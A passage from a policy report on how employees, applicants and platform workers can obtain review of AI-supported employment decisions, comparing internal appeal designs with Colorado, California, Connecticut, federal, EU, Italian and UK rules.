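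Conversely, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out, the fact that one person might have succeeded had she belonged to a different group does not prove that the software discriminates against her group as a whole. A reviewer who finds such a case has good reason to look for others before concluding that there is a wider pattern.

A faulty model can also remain in use at several employers after a successful appeal. In the pymetrics data, 42 models were used for positions at more than one company, so someone who applied for two positions with the same model would have received the same score for both.

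Ordinary procedures also make it difficult to combine cases. The Acas Code does not cover grievances that a union representative brings for two or more employees, which have to go through the employer's own collective procedure (Acas, 2015). Courts can combine claims, but the parties may disagree about whether the claims are alike. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the applicants suing Workday want to proceed as a class because individual cases would be unrealistically expensive and complex. Workday replies that they have no common proof that it made hiring decisions for its clients, and that most customers never used one of the three features at issue. The court will hear the class question in March 2027. Workday's objection also applies to internal reviews, because two employers can use the same product with different settings. A reviewer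 who finds a fault in one setting has to establish where else it was used before assuming that everyone was affected.

Tsipursky recommends recording the outcome of every appeal so that an employer can spot patterns, for example that it keeps reversing rejections of women returning from career breaks. This takes little effort, but the record covers only people who appeal.

Instead of relying on appeals, an employer can search for suspect decisions itself. In a test of the re-scoring tool in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, reviewers found 55% of the harmed people by checking the 5% of decisions that the tool ranked highest, compared with 6% when they chose cases by group membership. The test is limited evidence because it used census data, not hiring data, and counted people as harmed if re-scoring changed their outcome, which is what the tool itself measures.

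The number of potential appeals is a further problem. The average employer in the pymetrics data had about 11,000 applications without a recommendation over four years. If about 7% of these led to an appeal, the rate among disciplined employees in Colvin's telecoms survey, the employer would receive nearly 200 appeals a year. The rate could be far lower, since applicants can apply elsewhere, or higher, since a chatbot can now write the appeal. Employers already complain about chatbot-written appeals. BCLP's *The New Acas Code* (2026), a law firm's note, describes AI-assisted grievances as often lengthy and hard to follow.

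### The case for keeping the ordinary appeal

Employers still have reasons to keep their existing procedures. Managers and union representatives know the rules, many have handled appeals before, and a British employer that unreasonably ignores the Acas Code risks a larger award against it. A new channel would start without these advantages. The Houston case also supports the existing model to some extent, because the judge did not criticise the hearings that Texas law provided, and the problem was that teachers lacked evidence to use in them.

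Software can also make a decision easier to review than a manager's judgement. A manager who thought an applicant "wasn't a good fit" may not remember why six months later, and nobody can rerun the interview. A score can be exact, and an unchanged model will usually reproduce it from the same data. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, years after some of them had applied. At least 52 models recommended each applicant.

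These advantages depend on the employer keeping the data and the model version used in the decision, and on the vendor letting someone use them. SAS had records of every Houston score, but they didn't help the teachers.

### Three ways to combine them

The simplest option is to extend the grievance procedure. The employer would tell employees when software had contributed to a decision, and would give both the employee and the appeal manager the data the software used. This would be enough when the employee can supply a missing fact, for example that her activity score was low because she was on leave. It would not have helped in Houston, where the appeal manager would have received a number that the district could not check. It would also do little for applicants unless the employer held hundreds of hearings.

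A second option is to keep the ordinary appeal but add a specialist step. The appeal manager could ask someone with access to the software to rerun a score with corrected data, try different inputs and look for other people affected by the same fault. The employee would still have her companion, her hearing and the protection of the Code. The main risk is that the manager defers to the specialist as readily as the first manager deferred to the score, so the specialist should report what the tests found and leave the decision to the manager. Because the step would also slow down appeals, it makes sense only when the employee disputes the software's output or the manager cannot explain it.

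The third option is a separate channel for AI-supported decisions. For applicants and platform workers, this is often the only realistic one, because they have no grievance procedure to extend. The process can be fairly simple. Tsipursky proposes that employers give notice and a category of reason, let the applicant correct errors and add context, and then have a person assess the application afresh.

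For employees, a separate channel is harder to justify. Acas suggests that employers may want separate procedures for bullying, harassment and whistleblowing, but an employee with one of those complaints knows what it is about. Someone dismissed for poor performance may not know how much her manager relied on a software rating rather than his own observations. She would have to guess which channel to use or split her case between two, and might miss a deadline as a result.

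The specialist step therefore looks best for employees, and a separate channel looks best for applicants and platform workers. The same specialists should serve both and keep a single record of faults, so that an error found in one applicant's case leads someone to check the others. This conclusion is based on how cases like Houston's went wrong, not on a trial of the three options. Whichever option an employer chooses, it needs to secure the right to inspect and rerun scores before signing a contract with the vendor.

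## What do US laws require?

No federal law gives private-sector workers a general right to have an AI-supported decision reviewed, so what they can demand depends on their state. Colorado comes closest to requiring a second-level review. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order currently stops the state from enforcing it. California has focused on checking before a decision is made, and Connecticut has required some employers to disclose when AI was involved.

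### Which decisions Colorado's law covers

In 2024, Colorado first passed a law to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the state never implemented it. In May 2026, the state passed a narrower replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly), which covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

Colorado's act regulates software that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make or assist a decision about a person. This definition covers more than AI, and Mondaq's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations On Employers* (2026) notes that employers have used many such tools for years. The act excludes calculators, spell-checkers, simple spreadsheets and tools that only summarise or organise information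 for a person to read. It therefore covers a program that rates a job interview, but probably not one that only transcribes it.

The decision must concern access to a job, selection for it or pay. Routine scheduling and workflow management don't count. The right to a review arises only after an "adverse outcome", which means a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces an opportunity or its pay. Rejections and dismissals clearly qualify. A written warning that leaves the employee's job and pay untouched may not, even though it can be a step toward dismissal.

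The software must also "materially influence" the decision, which means its output must be more than a trivial factor ("non-de minimis" in the act) and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the field. The software doesn't have to make the decision alone. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, 2026) stresses that the act, unlike some other state laws, has no exemption for employers who have a person check every output.

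Employers might still have argued in every case that the score hadn't really mattered. The state's Department of Law, headed by the attorney general, made that harder with rules adopted on 19 November 2026. The rules do this mainly by presuming that a tool's result materially influenced a decision if the tool scores, ranks, classifies or recommends a person and the employer looks at the result before or during the decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiter's newsletter, quotes the adopted text.

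To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the person who decided independently analysed substantial information other than the output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A past decision that went against the software also helps. In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the scores, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

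Colorado's law can also cover applicants who are screened out before anyone reads their files. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), a tool may materially influence a decision when the employer uses it to filter or narrow what the decision-maker sees, or to decide without meaningful human involvement.

If an employer rebuts the presumption, the act no longer covers the decision, and the affected person has no right under it to a disclosure or a review. An employer can therefore comply either by offering a second-level review or by doing a careful first-level check and documenting it. In Colorado, the manager in the ICO's case study might rebut the presumption for a green candidate he turned down, but probably not for the red candidates he only glanced at. This division seems reasonable, since the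 people who got the least attention the first time keep the right to ask for a review. However, a finalist whom a manager examined carefully but misjudged may get no review.

### Who is left out

The act protects employees and applicants who live in Colorado, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers applicants who live elsewhere. Mondaq's note on the amended law reads the act as excluding them, while National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) warns that it may cover out-of-state applicants for Colorado jobs. The second reading fits the text better, because the definition separately includes "any individual" whom a business in Colorado evaluates for an opportunity there.

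The act doesn't cover most platform workers, because it applies only to work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship. A driver whom the law treats as an independent contractor therefore can't use it to contest a deactivation. Some places have passed separate laws on deactivation, which a later section describes.

The act may not cover public employees either. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Law, in the cover letter to the revised draft rules it published in October, said the act does not apply to state and local governments. A Colorado schoolteacher with a secret score like the ones in Houston would then still have to rely on the Constitution.

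### What the employer must disclose

An employer must give notice that it uses a covered tool before the tool influences a decision. A prominent public notice near the point where people apply is enough. The more useful disclosure comes afterwards. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the employer must send the affected person:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the part the software played in it;
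- a simple way to ask for more, including the software's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of her rights to correct data and request a human review.

If she asks for the additional information, Staney reports, the adopted rules give the employer 15 days to supply it.

This directly addresses the problem that applicants often don't know software was involved, but the act doesn't expressly require the employer to tell an applicant her score or why she was rejected. The Colorado Department of Law's first draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026), would have required both. Lawyers read the October draft differently. Mondaq's note says the Department removed the separate duty to give the principal reasons, while National Law Review's account still lists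 the reasons and the score among the required contents of a notice. Employers preparing notices should check this point in the adopted text, because an applicant who knows only that "an automated system contributed" has little to say in a request for review.

The affected person can also ask for her personal data and have factual errors corrected, but the act doesn't require an employer to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". For example, she can have a wrong graduation date changed, but if the software gave her a score of 0.48 based on correct data, only a review can help her.

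Developers must also give employers a general description of what the tool is for, its known limitations, and instructions for monitoring it and carrying out a human review. Both developers and employers can withhold trade secrets if they say they are doing so. Employers must keep compliance records for three years, which may include the version of the software they used. This is better than what the Houston teachers had, but it doesn't require a developer to rerun a score or let anyone else recalculate it, so a company in SAS's position could comply and still leave the reviewer unable to check it.

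### What counts as meaningful human review

On request, the employer must offer an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", to the extent commercially reasonable. The act defines this as review by someone the employer designates who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained for the task, consider the available relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its material limitations, the categories of data used and the principal factors that produced it.

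Primary evidence presumably means material such as a CV, a work sample or a sales record, rather than a score derived from it. The definition therefore encourages a fresh assessment but doesn't require one, because the reviewer doesn't have to disregard the first result. The ban on defaulting to the output is meant to prevent automation bias, but it is hard to enforce because a reviewer who confirms 98 out of 100 rejections may be deferring to the software, or the software may have been right in those 98 cases.

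More basically, the definition doesn't require the reviewer to be a different person. A recruiter who rejected an applicant could reopen the file, read the CV more carefully and satisfy every element of the statutory test, but this would not be a second-level review.

The August draft would have filled this gap. It called, "whenever feasible", for an independent reviewer who had not made the original decision and was not a subordinate of the person who had. It also barred senior managers from steering the reviewer and required the employer to protect the reviewer from retaliation. According to Mondaq, the October draft kept both protections and allowed employers to use an outside reviewer if the contract barred the employer from influencing individual outcomes.

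The adopted rules kept three other features of the August draft. Staney reports that the employer must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and may not use AI in the review. National Law Review (2026) reports that the rules still list factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable. Its summary doesn't state whether the clause on the reviewer's independence survived. That clause matters more than the deadlines, because without it employers in Colorado could ask the original decision-maker to review her own decision. An employer would be wise to appoint someone new in any case, since the original decision-maker will find it difficult to prove that she reconsidered with an open mind.

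The August draft's bar on AI assistance applied only to automated decision-making technology ("ADMT"), which the act defines to exclude tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate. The October draft expressly allowed such tools to help. If the adopted rules use the term in the same way, a reviewer could have software condense a long performance file, but could not ask it whether the dismissal was justified. The distinction is thin, because a summary that leaves out the employee's best evidence can affect the result just as a recommendation can.

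The deadlines suit dismissed employees better than applicants. An employer can take 30 days to disclose the decision and another 45 to review it, so an applicant who asks for a review on the day she hears from the employer may wait 75 days in total. By then someone else will probably have the job. Under the August draft, employers were to suspend the adverse outcome during a review "where possible", but the act doesn't require them to hold a post open.

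### How deep the review must go

The August draft also addressed what makes a review meaningful in a given case. Its test was whether the review could change the outcome, and its worked examples came from housing and credit. These were proposals, not law, but they show how the Department approached a question employers will face.

In one example, a landlord's software counts violations of a rental agreement against a tenant, and she has evidence that investigators cleared her of some of them. The software never had this information, so checking it wouldn't help, and the reviewer must look at her evidence. In another example, the software predicts that a tenant with a spotless record won't pay. The reviewer should suspect a malfunction and examine the software. If the landlord can't fix it, the reviewer must make a new decision based on the tenant's own evidence.

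In the third example, a store's software rejects a shopper's application for a credit card at the till. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the store's threshold, and confirms the refusal. Under the draft, the reviewer does not have to look at the underlying evidence.

Under the same reasoning, the reviewer of a hiring decision would only confirm that an applicant's score of 0.48 is below the cut-off of 0.5. That is hard to reconcile with the act, which defines a meaningful review as one in which the reviewer considers primary evidence. Checking the score against the threshold may be enough for a credit card application, because the decision rests almost entirely on the score. An employer, however, uses a test score to predict whether the applicant can do the job, and her work history may contradict that prediction even when the software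 has worked perfectly. Employers would do better to follow the statutory definition than the credit card example.

### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

This phrase is the main limit on the right, and the act doesn't define it. National Law Review reports that the relevant factors under the adopted rules include the potential harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and whether qualified reviewers are available. An employer that declines a review on these grounds must support its decision with specific evidence.

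Because the employer bears the burden of proof, it couldn't refuse reviews just by saying that it gets too many applications. It would have to show how many people ask for reviews, how long a review takes and who could carry it out. The number of requests matters most, and it may be much smaller than the number of rejections. If a thousand applicants fall below a cut-off and 20 ask for a review, the employer would have to justify refusing those 20 reviews.

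Harm counts in favour of a review, so a dismissed employee should have a stronger claim than someone rejected for one of many jobs they applied for. The August draft added a presumption that review is reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies a basic human need. The October draft gave food, shelter and required medical care as examples. Employment is not among the examples, although losing a job can put all three at risk.

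The words "to the extent" also suggest that a partial review may be possible. An employer that can't fully reassess every rejected applicant might still be able to check that each complainant's file was complete and the test ran properly, and reserve the fuller review for people who point to something specific. The risk is that the limited check becomes standard. Business groups already dispute what the rules will cost, which a later section covers.

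### Who can enforce it, and when

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. It creates no private right of action, so an applicant whose employer ignores her request for a review can complain to the state but can't sue to get one. If the attorney general thinks the employer can fix the violation, he must first send the employer a notice and allow 60 days to fix it. He can skip this step if the employer has broken the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the notice requirement expires at the start of 2030.

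The state has budgeted little for enforcement. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190, assuming it would need an extra two-fifths of a full-time post. That might be enough to pursue an employer that offers no reviews at all, but not to check the quality of individual reviews. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on the actions he has brought and the notice periods he has offered, which will show whether the act is being enforced.

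The attorney general has said that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement is not binding, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. Workers could object that the statement is too lenient, because careless reviews offered in good faith are likely to be the most common failure and are neither egregious nor intentional.

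A lawsuit has delayed even this limited enforcement. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. The case continued after the legislature replaced that law. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the federal court in Colorado to block the act, and the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. Counting from 19 November, the 28 days end on 17 December 2026, though xAI may decide not to file.

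The attorney general must still issue an opinion on the rules, and the Department must then file them with Colorado's secretary of state. They become final 20 days after publication. The order restricts enforcement but doesn't change the act's effective date, so an employer that waits for the court could have two weeks to build a review process that it should already have been running.

The act leaves discrimination law intact, and complying with the act is no defence to a claim under another law. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between the employer and the software developer according to how responsible each was, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own violations to the other. An employer that holds a proper review and finds that its vendor's tool marks down older applicants therefore has a reason to act on the finding.

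### California's check before dismissal

As introduced, California's 2025 bill SB 7 would have let workers appeal AI-supported decisions and set deadlines for the employer. Amendments seem to have removed the appeal. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that October would have required notices, access to data, and a human check when an employer relied mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone.

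Newsom signed a successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires an employer to find other evidence that supports the software's output before relying on that output to discipline or dismiss a worker. In the Australian case of the database manager, his late arrivals at meetings and his own admissions might have been enough to corroborate the logs.

Corroboration has a large advantage over Colorado's approach because nobody has to ask for it. Few of the disciplined employees in Colvin's telecoms survey appealed, whereas a duty to corroborate applies to every covered decision, including those against people who don't know their rights or are afraid to use them. Corroboration also happens before the employee has lost any pay.

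Corroboration is still only a first-level check. The manager who wants to dismiss an employee can also be the one who corroborates the case against her, and he will probably stop looking after finding evidence that fits. That evidence may also have the same flaw as the original. If an employee's activity score is low because she was on leave, her sales figures and message count will be low too, and a manager could cite both as corroboration. Someone has to ask the employee what happened, which corroboration doesn't guarantee.

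Colorado's right also extends to rejected applicants, whom California's rule on discipline and dismissal does not cover. Neither law would give a dismissed Californian an appeal to a second manager, as the Acas Code gives a British employee.

### California's privacy regulations

California's privacy agency has made a second set of rules under the state's consumer privacy law. They apply to for-profit companies that do business in the state and meet certain thresholds, and they cover "significant decisions", including decisions about jobs and pay. Businesses that already use the regulated software must comply by 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation*, the rules also cover independent contracting opportunities, so platform workers may have rights in California that they lack under Colorado's act.

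California's regulations apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer is exempt from them if someone who understands the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's law covers an employer when a score is a non-trivial factor in the decision. Zweifel-Keegan calls the two thresholds vastly different. In practice, California's rule mainly gives employers an incentive to have a real first-level check.

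A company that lets software decide must tell people beforehand and normally let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output and must consider what the affected person submits. Employers have a practical reason to offer this second-level review, because opt-outs require them to run a manual process alongside the automated one, whereas appeals come only from people who received an unfavorable decision.

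A company can also refuse opt-outs in hiring without offering an appeal if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the work, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers allocating work and pay. Neither exception covers dismissal. The appeal is therefore most likely to matter to someone whom software has dismissed, and least likely to help an applicant who failed an automated test.

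### Connecticut and the federal government

Connecticut's 2026 act began to apply on 1 October. Mills reports that employers must now disclose, in the notices federal law requires before large layoffs, whether the layoff involved AI. The disclosure doesn't entitle anyone to a review, but it could help people use rights they have under other laws. In a case like Meta's, it would at least put the employer's answer on record before a dispute began. But an employer that regards its rankings as management information and its decisions as made by people may answer no in good faith.

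In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 on the government's own use of AI. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including effects on access to employment. Agencies that use AI this way must train the people who operate it and keep suitable human oversight. They must also give affected individuals timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. They can use an existing appeal process for this.

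On paper, the memorandum is the clearest American commitment to both a human check first and an appeal afterwards, but it is fragile. Its "principal basis" threshold is higher than Colorado's, the phrase "where appropriate" gives agencies wide discretion, and officials can waive the requirements for a particular use. It is a White House instruction to agencies, not a statute, and it replaced a memorandum that was only a year old. It places no duties on private employers.

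### Which laws create a second-level review?

| Law | Start | First-level check | Second-level review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Not required, but a well-documented one can take a decision outside the act | On request after an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable. The act doesn't say that the reviewer must be a new person |
| California, SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Required: corroboration before discipline or dismissal | No |
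| California, privacy regulations | Compliance by 1 January 2027 | Not required, but a genuine one takes a decision outside the rules | Only if the company offers a human appeal in place of an opt-out |
| Connecticut, layoff disclosure | 1 October 2026 | No | No |
| Federal agencies, M-25-21 | Issued April 2025 | Required for high-impact AI | Required where appropriate, through a new or existing appeal |

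## What do European and UK laws require?

In the European Union, the right to contest an automated decision comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018 and protects applicants, employees and platform workers in both the public and private sectors. Anyone it protects can complain to a regulator or sue, whereas a rejected applicant in Colorado can complain but not sue. However, the European right applies only when a decision is in effect fully automated, while Colorado's covers any decision in which a score plays more than a trivial part.

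### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR bars decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A dismissal has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of a similarly significant effect.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person is involved in making it. For the decision to fall outside Article 22, the person must be able to change it, under both the ICO's test and guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2018. The guidelines also require the person to consider all the relevant data.

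An employer can let software decide alone only when doing so is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Consent is normally not valid in employment because the two sides have unequal power, as Dagnino notes in *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, a commentary on Italy's new rules. Most employers therefore have to rely on the contract exception. Under the 2018 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. The need for software to decide whom to dismiss is much less clear.

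An employer that relies on consent or the contract exception must at least let the affected person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Together these rights amount to a second-level review on request, although the reviewer may be the first person to look at the case. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should assess the case thoroughly, including anything the affected person adds. The employer normally has one month to respond, with two more if the request is complex, and does not have to keep the job open in the meantime.

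If none of the exceptions applies, the decision is unlawful even if no one objects. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### When the score is the decision

Employers often buy scores from another company, so each can easily claim that the other made the decision. The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem in a credit case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, predicted how likely people were to repay loans and supplied the scores to banks. After a bank refused a customer a loan, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

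In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, only the bank would have had to explain the score, and it did not understand how the agency had produced it.

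By the same reasoning, a testing company's "do not recommend" could itself be the decision if an employer rejects nearly everyone who receives it. The applicant could then demand a review from the testing company, which can rerun the test. That would be valuable with a vendor like pymetrics, which reused one set of game results for several positions.

Applying the ruling to hiring is complicated, though. SCHUFA was responsible for its own scoring, while many hiring vendors process data on an employer's instructions, which leaves the employer responsible. The court also didn't define "draws strongly". An employer that rejects 99% of low scorers almost certainly draws strongly on the score, but one that rejects 70% might not.

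### A right to a usable explanation

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an unfavourable automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how the assessment was made. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

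Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would satisfy this duty, because she could not understand or use it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data. For example, a rejected applicant might be told that she would have passed without a gap in her CV.

The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the affected person may see. In Houston, by contrast, SAS's secrecy prevented teachers from checking their scores at all. The European ruling entitles people to an explanation but not to a recalculation. An employer can argue that it doesn't owe this explanation when a manager made the decision, because the ruling concerned a decision that fell under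 Article 22.

The EU may amend Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision, which would make automated shortlisting easier to justify. The Council, which represents the national governments, seems less enthusiastic. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council draft appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council has since agreed its negotiating position, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

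### The Platform Work Directive

Platform workers have the most detailed right to a review in European law, at least on paper. It comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It covers decisions "taken or supported" by software that significantly affect a worker, so a platform cannot avoid a review by having a person approve the result. Most of its rules on software also protect people who are genuinely self-employed. The procedure for a deactivation works as follows:

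1. A human being must make the decision to restrict, suspend or close the account.
2. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and access to a trained contact person who can discuss the facts with her.
3. The worker, or in some countries a representative acting for her, can ask for a review.
4. The platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request.
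5. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or offer adequate compensation if it cannot.

In the last case, the platform must also prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or withdrawing it. This partly solves the problem of successful appeals that leave a faulty system in place. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of software-supported decisions at least every two years and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

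The procedure has some weak points. The "Human review" article does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who closed the account. The platform must correct a decision only if it infringed the worker's rights, and some mistakes may not. A platform might accept that it misread a customer's complaint and still argue that its contract allowed the deactivation.

The two-week deadline for correction also runs, oddly, from "the adoption of the decision", apparently meaning the original one. If a courier asks for a review ten days after losing her account, the platform has another two weeks to reply, so the deadline for correction can pass before the review ends. National laws could fix this by counting from the end of the review.

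The directive requires platforms to tell applicants about the software they use before recruitment begins, but it gives the right to a review only to people who already perform platform work. That right does not extend to workers who count as business users under a separate EU regulation on online platforms.

Enforcement looks stronger than in Colorado. Courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. Workers are protected from retaliation for complaining. If a worker shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed her for using her rights, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. Data protection regulators can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum.

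### Who met the deadline

Only four EU countries, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement from two days before the deadline, listed the same countries except Lithuania and reported that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law.

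The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not companies, so a courier in Germany generally cannot sue a private platform for breaking a rule that Germany has not yet adopted. Until it does, she has to rely on the GDPR, under which a platform can argue that a person made the decision.

The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines, but this is slow. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that on the day of the deadline the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". Human Rights Watch suggests that some governments may be waiting to see whether the EU weakens the directive, since employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute is not surprised that countries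 missed the deadline, especially those with recent or upcoming elections. She is more worried that Czechia could use the new law to reduce other labour protections, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk, and generally treats those used to recruit, promote, dismiss or monitor workers as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can interpret the output, override it and stay alert to automation bias. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which could help a reviewer reconstruct what happened.

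Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final choice, so it covers many decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

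But the act contains no general right of appeal, so an employer that has explained a rejection does not have to reconsider it. An applicant who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems, but that authority enforces the act and does not decide whether the applicant should have been interviewed. Oversight under the act happens mostly at the first level, before or while the employer makes the decision.

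These rules also do not yet apply to employment. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed that date, citing delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives the same date for employers' duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Under the act, systems already on the market before the rules apply are covered only if their design changes significantly, so some older hiring tools could remain exempt after 2027.

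### Italy's decree

Italy's Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 applies to employers that use AI, and its employment rules took effect on 23 October. Article 41 prohibits final decisions about hiring, changes to a job, discipline, performance assessments or dismissal that are based solely on automated processing. Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) explains that a person with real and independent power must decide, and that an employee cannot waive this protection.

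A reviewer's signature alone is unlikely to be enough. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* says businesses should check that the decision-maker can understand the information behind an output, consider the individual's circumstances and depart from the recommendation. An employee can also ask for an explanation of the decision, including how AI contributed and the main parameters the employer considered. National Law Review's *Italy’s Legislative Decree No. 179 Addresses AI in Employment Decisions* adds that a person has to provide this explanation.

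A decision that breaches the human-decision rule is null and void, and in Italian law a void dismissal normally leads to reinstatement. An employee could therefore win her case without proving that she had done her job well, because nobody had independently decided to dismiss her. If a manager considered her case independently but got it wrong, the decree entitles her to an explanation but not to an internal review, so she would have to challenge the dismissal under ordinary employment law.

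The largest omission is candidate selection. The decree does not treat searching for and selecting candidates as a final hiring decision, even when the software excludes someone from the next stage. Dagnino calls this pragmatic, since employers already screen applicants without human involvement, but finds it hard to justify because exclusion affects an applicant in the same way at any stage. It is also unclear where selection ends. For example, an employer might let software narrow the applicants to two and have a manager choose between them based on the software's recommendation.

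Rejected applicants in Italy can still rely on the GDPR and discrimination law. It is less certain that they can demand the explanation the decree grants to workers, as the lawyer Ettore Di Stefano points out in Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026).

### The United Kingdom's safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with the looser Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. An employer no longer needs one of the three exceptions before it lets software make a significant decision, unless the decision uses specially protected data, such as information about health or ethnicity. As safeguards, the employer must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

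Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Employers can therefore either let software decide and provide the safeguards, or involve a person meaningfully, in which case the safeguards don't apply.

Many employers seem to have done neither. Most of those that gave evidence to the ICO believed that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went forward. The ICO concluded that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications, and managers often seemed unlikely to open the files of low-scoring candidates.

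The problem may be worse among employers that did not volunteer evidence. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

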